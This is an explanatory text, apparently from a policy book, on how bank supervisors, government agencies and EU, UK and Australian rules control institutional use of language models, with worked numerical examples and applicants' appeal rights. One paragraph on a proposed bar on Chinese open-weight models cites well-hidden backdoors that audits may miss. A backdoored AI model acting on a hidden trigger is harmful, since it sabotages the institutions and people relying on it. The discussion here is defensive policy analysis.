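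For live work, two independent searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the model finds 20 relevant decisions, a lawyer who hasn't seen its list finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The model has found 12 of the lawyer's 15, or 80%. If its 20 are also 80% of all the relevant decisions, there are about 25 in total. Together they have found 23, so about two are probably still missing.

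If the lists shared only five decisions, the estimate would be 60, and the lawyer would know to keep looking. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If the lawyer's and the model's searches both favour famous cases, they will tend to miss the same obscure ones, so the true number missing is likely to be higher than the estimate.

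## Controls in finance and public services

Doctors and lawyers who sign off on a model's work risk their licences, but most decisions about loans and benefits don't require a licensed professional's signature. A bank or public office makes thousands of these decisions under one procedure, so a single fault can affect everyone with a similar case, and the institution is responsible for the result. Regulators in finance and public services therefore focus on how institutions manage their systems, and much of what they publish is advice.

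### Models that a bank cannot fully validate

Bank supervisors dealt with a version of this problem in earlier statistical models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the models that banks use to price loans and predict losses. The guidance, usually known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, called for people who did not build a model to validate it before use by checking its theory, testing it and comparing its predictions with what happened.

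A bank sometimes has too little data, for example when it starts lending to solar farms and has no record of how often they default. Under SR 11-7, it could still use a model to set interest rates, but it had to document the gap, tell the model's users and senior management, and ensure that the uncertainty was "mitigated by other compensating controls". The bank could adjust the model's estimates in a cautious direction, give them less weight, or use the model only alongside another method. If validation revealed serious faults, the bank was to stop using the model or keep it under very tight constraints until the faults were fixed.

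SR 11-7 also warned banks not to rely too readily on cautious adjustments, because their effect in a complex model may not be obvious. A bank that raises its estimated default rate from 2% to 3% sets aside more money for losses, but it may also turn away sound borrowers. A bank can hardly make this kind of adjustment to a language model that writes letters, because details such as the appeal date in a refusal letter can't be made more cautious by a percentage, so it has to use the other options.

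The 2011 guidance also covered purchased models. If the seller withheld the code, the bank might have to rely more on comparing the model with others and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input and seeing how the output changes. The bank also needed a plan in case the product became unavailable. The same advice applies to a rented language model. For example, a sensitivity analysis could change a claimant's name while keeping the facts the same.

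### What the 2026 guidance keeps and leaves out

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdraws a handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

SR 26-2 keeps the main idea of the 2011 text. Validation generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model sooner. In that case the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2011 text mainly addressed missing data. An urgent business need is a looser reason than that, and a bank could use it to excuse poor planning, which the payment card industry does not accept as grounds for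 a compensating control.

The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology of a model it buys, but holds that the same principles apply. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have someone validate it, and keep checking its output against real outcomes.

The last of these checks works well for an ordinary credit model, even one whose workings are secret. Suppose a purchased model predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers, or 100 people, will default within a year. If the prediction is right, the number will usually fall between 80 and 120, so if 160 default, the bank knows the model is wrong. When a language model writes letters to customers, the bank gets no similar count of errors, because a customer who receives a wrong reason for a refusal may never find out. The bank has to create that data itself by having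 someone compare a sample of letters with the files.

SR 26-2 does not apply to language models. The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for these tools. The exclusion matters more for a language model that reads a business plan and returns a credit score than for one that only writes letters, because both the old and the new guidance define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. Under the 2011 text, a bank would have had good reason to validate the credit-scoring system like any other scoring model.

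SR 26-2 is advisory, even within its scope. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. OCC regulations also allow examiners to refer to guidance when they give examples of sound conduct. A bank that ignores the guidance may therefore face no criticism if it has no losses, but if it loses heavily on an unvalidated model, the agencies could act against the unsafe practice itself.

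*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an article in American Banker, defends this flexibility by arguing that nobody can fully validate a model whose behaviour changes after deployment and whose uses depend on its users' ingenuity. That is a fair description of many rented models. But SR 11-7 required a substitute for validation when nobody could fully validate a model. The difficulty of validating language models is a reason to be more specific about the substitutes, which SR 26-2 is not. The article also warns banks against relying only on a contract with the provider, since it may protect the bank's data without controlling what staff do with the output.

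### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, partly fills the gap by giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing generative and agentic systems. The title comes from an executive order of autumn 2026, after which some federal documents began to use "super intelligence" (SI) for what they had called artificial intelligence. The new name does not mean that the systems are more capable than people.

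The framework has sixteen components, starting with a defined purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by a law firm, a bank may write down before deployment:

- what the system is designed to do and not to do;
- who, or which other software, may call on it;
- which data and systems it may reach, and what actions it could take;
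- when a person must review its work or suspend it.

This covers most of the limits on use a benefits office would need. The bank may also link the record to its systems inventory so that each system has a named owner.

The next component sorts uses by risk. The OCC suggests judging risk by the potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much of its power to decide or act the bank hands over), rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

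The harm formula gives the same answer for plausible numbers. Suppose the simple agent makes 100,000 payments a year and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account, at an average loss of $5,000. If nobody reviews the payments, the expected harm is $50,000 a year. The drafting model writes 20,000 internal memos a year, and 5% contain a serious error. Readers catch a third of these errors, and each of the others wastes $10 of someone's time, so the expected harm is about $6,700 a year. This is less than a seventh of the harm from the simple agent, even though the drafting model's error rate is 500 times as high.

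Including human oversight in the risk rating is a weakness because a bank could count the same reviewer twice, once to lower the rating and again as the control. An examiner can avoid this by asking for a rating without the controls, a rating with them, and evidence for the difference.

The framework uses the usual definitions of human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision, but adds that someone who monitors a system needs the "practical ability" to intervene as well as the authority. That ability is hard to ensure for payments. If an agent sends two payments a second and the person watching takes 90 seconds to notice and stop a fault, 180 payments will already have gone out. A cap on the number or value of payments per minute would limit the damage more than having an employee who reacts faster.

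Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For example, a bank's chatbot might answer two million questions a year and, once in 100,000 answers, wrongly assure a customer that pausing loan payments will not affect their credit record. It would mislead 20 people a year, even though its average accuracy would look excellent. A random sample of 1,000 answers a month would have only about an 11% chance of including any of those 20 answers over the year. The bank would do better to search all the transcripts for questions about pausing payments and have someone read those.

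Under the framework, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a fault, contain it, suspend the system and continue by other means if the use is more consequential or autonomous. For example, a bank that uses a language model for lending might work without it one day a quarter. Morrison Foerster also mentions outside agents that reach the bank through its ordinary channels. A customer's own AI assistant could ask the bank to move money, and the bank would then depend on a model it had not chosen or tested.

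The OCC describes its framework as a resource for examiners that sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under the framework, examiners should not treat super intelligence as a separate category of risk, and they should adapt their questions to the bank's size and the importance of the use.

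A sensible bank will prepare for examiners' questions even though the guidance is not legally binding. Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Reuters) that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind. This informal pressure may lead banks to keep good records of purpose and permission, because those are easy to show an examiner. It is less likely to lead them to measure a detection rate, because measurement costs more and the result might look bad.

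### State examiners, and supervisors abroad

State regulators acted before the OCC did. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI framework for examining state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though the OCC supervises the very largest, which are national banks.

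The state framework covers generative AI, which the federal guidance on model risk omits (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). For seven weeks, a small state bank with a customer chatbot could look up what its examiner might ask, while a national bank with the same chatbot had no comparable document. Like the OCC's version, the framework is a resource for examiners. But its list of documents has a practical effect that a general principle lacks, because a bank that has never tested its chatbot has no test results to give the examiner.

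Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has principles for managing model risk, which have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Their definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so a language model that sorts complaints or summarises a borrower's accounts can fall under the same principles as a credit model. The authority expects banks to consider restricting a model when validation finds significant deficiencies, and to treat the use of an unvalidated model as a temporary exception that senior people know about.

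Canada's banking supervisor is taking a similar approach to Britain's. Its guideline on model risk, which takes effect in May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. The drawback of this approach is that banks have to fit language models into a process designed for numerical forecasts. But it also requires a bank to justify using a model it has not validated, even if the model is new and changing quickly. For customers, that seems a better starting point than the US exclusion.

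### How far an examiner can press

US examiners also have less room to object than before. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the aim as turning examiners' attention away from process and documentation.

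An examiner who looks only for threats to a bank could reasonably pass over the failure of a compensating control, because such a control consists largely of process and its failure may not show in the accounts. Suppose a bank's model gives 2,000 customers a year wrong information that costs each of them $400. The total is $800,000, which is less than 0.003% of the assets of a $30 billion bank. The loss seriously harms the customers but does not threaten the bank, so the customers would have to depend on consumer-protection law instead. There is still a case for examiners to focus on threats to the bank. Banks have long complained that examiners criticise missing paperwork at institutions that are in no danger, and signatures are poor evidence that a review took place.

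The policy has opponents. In September, after a year in which federal agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance, state attorneys general warned Congress about AI and the financial system and urged it to move in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee later called on regulators to scrap the limits on examiners' criticism of banks, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). That argument mainly concerns attacks on banks. The harm to misinformed customers is arguably a stronger reason to scrap the limits, because banks already have strong reasons to protect themselves from attackers and much less reason to look for small losses among their customers.

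### High-impact uses in US federal agencies

Federal agencies must follow rules set by the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 memorandum in April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to important services. AI used to decide who receives a federal benefit normally qualifies. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. It is better to classify a use before considering its oversight, and the OCC's framework would be stronger if it took the same approach.

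The April 2025 text sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

| Minimum practice | What it would mean for a federal benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Test before deployment | Run past claims through the tool under realistic conditions |
| Assess the impact | Write down the purpose, the data, the effects on rights and who accepts the risk |
| Monitor | Look for worse performance and harm after the launch |
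| Train the operators | Teach adjudicators how the tool fails |
| Provide human oversight | Give someone the power to intervene, and a fail-safe where practicable |
| Offer a remedy | Give claimants human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Consult | Ask users and the public for their views |

The testing rule includes a compensating control for closed models. An agency with no access to the code, model or data must use another method, such as sending questions to the service and observing the answers, or giving the supplier test cases and obtaining the results. Questioning the service directly provides much better evidence, because a supplier that runs the test itself can see the cases in advance and could report the best of several attempts. An agency with no alternative should at least hold back some cases and compare the results later.

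M-25-21 gave agencies a year to put the practices in place. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, with two exceptions.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers, reconsider them every year and report them to the budget office. The critical-operations ground needs scrutiny, because almost any agency with a backlog could describe its work as critical. A waiver does not make the system safer, so an agency that grants one without adding some other measure is accepting the risk.

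The second exception is for pilots, which can skip the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer tracks them. This suits a trial on ten award letters that staff can correct within a week. But if an error could cause someone to lose their home, an agency would be wise to follow the practices anyway, however few people take part.

A further memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, added purchasing terms about the political neutrality of language models but left these practices in place. M-25-21 was weaker in one respect than the 2024 memorandum it replaced, which required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. The seven practices include an appeal but no such notice, and a claimant who does not know that a model was involved is unlikely to ask whether it made the same mistake in other cases.

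The memorandum also does not cover a state unemployment office, because it applies only to federal agencies. The office could adopt the seven practices voluntarily, but no federal official would order it to stop using a language model if it failed to carry them out.

### The EU's fundamental-rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. Banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life and health cover must do the same. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank would have to assess its lending model but not necessarily the model that freezes a customer's card.

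The assessment has six parts. The institution describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer. It then explains how humans will supervise the system and what the institution will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The institution must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when any of this changes.

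The part of Article 27 about affected groups might be the most valuable for the benefits office. A manager who has to list them would probably think of seasonal workers and people who have worked in two states, and could then include their cases in the tests. But Article 27 does not require the office to run any tests, so an institution could accurately describe a risk of wrong refusals, name the adjudicator who will review them, and never find out how often the model or the adjudicator is wrong. The US memorandum firmly requires testing but gives less detail about who might be harmed. An office that listed the affected groups and tested the model on their cases would have a better basis for its controls than either rule provides.

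The institution also does not have to wait for the authority's approval after notifying it, and in similar cases it may rely on an assessment that it or the provider made earlier. Reuse saves a small town from repeating work that a similar town has done. It becomes a problem when the provider's assessment assumes two reviewers with ten minutes per case, but the town has only one reviewer with three minutes per case.

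The duty will apply to the listed uses from December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk rules. Until then, institutions can use the six parts as a template.

### Guidance in Britain and Australia

British government bodies work under a mixture of advice and internal policy. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles, one of which is meaningful human control at the right stages. It recognises that nobody can approve each answer of a live chatbot before the user sees it, so it recommends full testing before launch, regular checks of the live service and a way for users to report errors. These measures are a sound substitute for approval when a wrong answer can be corrected, but they give less protection to people who act on an answer at once and cannot undo what they did.

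Central government departments must also publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains what the tool does, how people supervise it and what risks the department found. Publication lets a claimants' group learn that a tool exists and ask about it, but does not reduce the tool's error rate. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, about a year after the government made them mandatory.

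Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in September 2024 and applies to most federal agencies outside defence and intelligence. Each agency must name accountable officials and publish a statement on how it uses AI. A second version, in force since December 2025, added a register of the more significant uses, a named owner for each, and an impact assessment. The named owner matters because, when a supplier announces an update at short notice, someone has to decide whether the agency can still send letters written with the system.

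From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law also requires agencies and larger companies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions computer programs make or substantially assist, if those decisions could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Unlike the government policy, this duty is in legislation. However, it gives people only general information, not notice about their own case, and few people read a benefits office's privacy policy.

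Both countries have stronger protection in their ordinary law on public decisions. A British benefit claimant can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, and an Australian can take many federal decisions to the Administrative Review Tribunal. These rights apply whether or not a model was involved. But they work slowly and help only the people who use them. The Australian government had issued debt notices under the Robodebt scheme for about three years before it conceded in a court case in November 2019 that one of the debts was unlawful.

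### A limit based on a model's origin

These rules all govern how an institution uses a model. A proposal in the US Congress would instead exclude models based on their country of origin. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as companies that use Chinese models. The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

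This control limits use regardless of a model's audit level. It would bar a Chinese model that a federal contractor had tested on thousands of its own cases but allow an American model that nobody had tested.

The best argument for a rule that excludes suppliers on suspicion is that audits cannot reliably find some kinds of sabotage, such as a well-hidden backdoor. If no available check can rule out deliberate sabotage, it makes sense to consider who had the opportunity and a motive. For a contractor that works on military logistics, one successful backdoor could do enough harm to justify the exclusion.

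The argument is weaker for everyday errors. A model's country of origin does not predict how often it will misstate an appeal date. Some of the usual worries about foreign suppliers also do not apply to downloaded weights. A contractor that runs the model on its own machines need not send data abroad, and the developer cannot change that copy. If the contractor switched to a closed American model, it might be unable to keep using the same version or examine the weights, and so might know less about the model it uses.

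A ban would be hard to enforce as well. Companies adapt open models and sell the results under new names, so an agency may buy a product without knowing which model it is built on. The ban would have to require suppliers to disclose the base model and every later model built on it. This disclosure would be useful even without a ban, because an institution that knows the base model can look up the problems others have found in it.

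The chairs' recommendation is not law, but an agency that shares their concern could already require disclosure of a model's origin, keep untrusted models away from sensitive systems, and test every model on the agency's own cases, regardless of country of origin.

### What binds the institution, and what a person can demand

A framework written for examiners does little to help a refused applicant, who needs a right they can use themselves. Finance and public services differ a good deal in the rights they give applicants.

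| Setting | What the institution must do | What is mainly advice | What an affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank | Follow lending and consumer law, and operate safely | SR 26-2; the OCC's and the states' frameworks | Specific reasons for a refusal of credit |
| US federal agency | Follow M-25-21 for high-impact uses | Further technical guidance | The appeal that the benefit's own law provides |
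| US state unemployment office | Offer a fair hearing | M-25-21, if the office chooses to follow it | A hearing before an impartial tribunal |
| EU bank or public body | Follow data-protection law now, and Article 27 from December 2027 | Early use of the Article 27 template | Human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, and an explanation |
| UK public body | Follow data-protection and public law, and publish records if it is in central government | The AI Playbook | Human intervention in significant automated decisions, and often a tribunal |
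| Australian federal agency | Follow the government's AI policy and privacy law | Technical guidance | Review of many decisions by a tribunal |

In US lending, an applicant's main right is to learn why credit was refused. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

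This right limits what a bank can safely do with a language model. If the model reads an application and recommends refusal, it can also generate a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not describe what led to the recommendation. A bank that sends it to the customer could unknowingly give a false reason. A safer design uses a conventional scoring model to assess the application and calculate which factors lowered the score. The language model then only puts those factors into plain words, and software checks that the letter contains all of them and no others.

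The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot assume that having a person sign off on the final decision exempts the score from the rule.

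The court went further in 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. This is a high standard for a language model. An institution that cannot give such an explanation has reason to keep the model out of the decision and use it only for the wording.

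Britain loosened its restrictions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept the right to human intervention for significant ones. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Whether an official was meaningfully involved is therefore a legal question, and an office that records only signatures will have trouble answering it. Records of review time, files opened and drafts changed would be better evidence.

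United States federal law requires states to offer unemployment insurance claimants a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal as a condition of receiving money to run the program. At the hearing, claimants can dispute the facts and the rule the office applied. Bank customers have nothing quite like this, since a lender must explain a refusal but usually does not have to hear an appeal or lend to anyone.

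The right to a hearing still depends on a letter that gives the correct deadline. Many states accept a late appeal for good cause, and an office that gave out the wrong date should not oppose a late appeal. The office can also have ordinary software insert the deadline and appeal instructions into every refusal.
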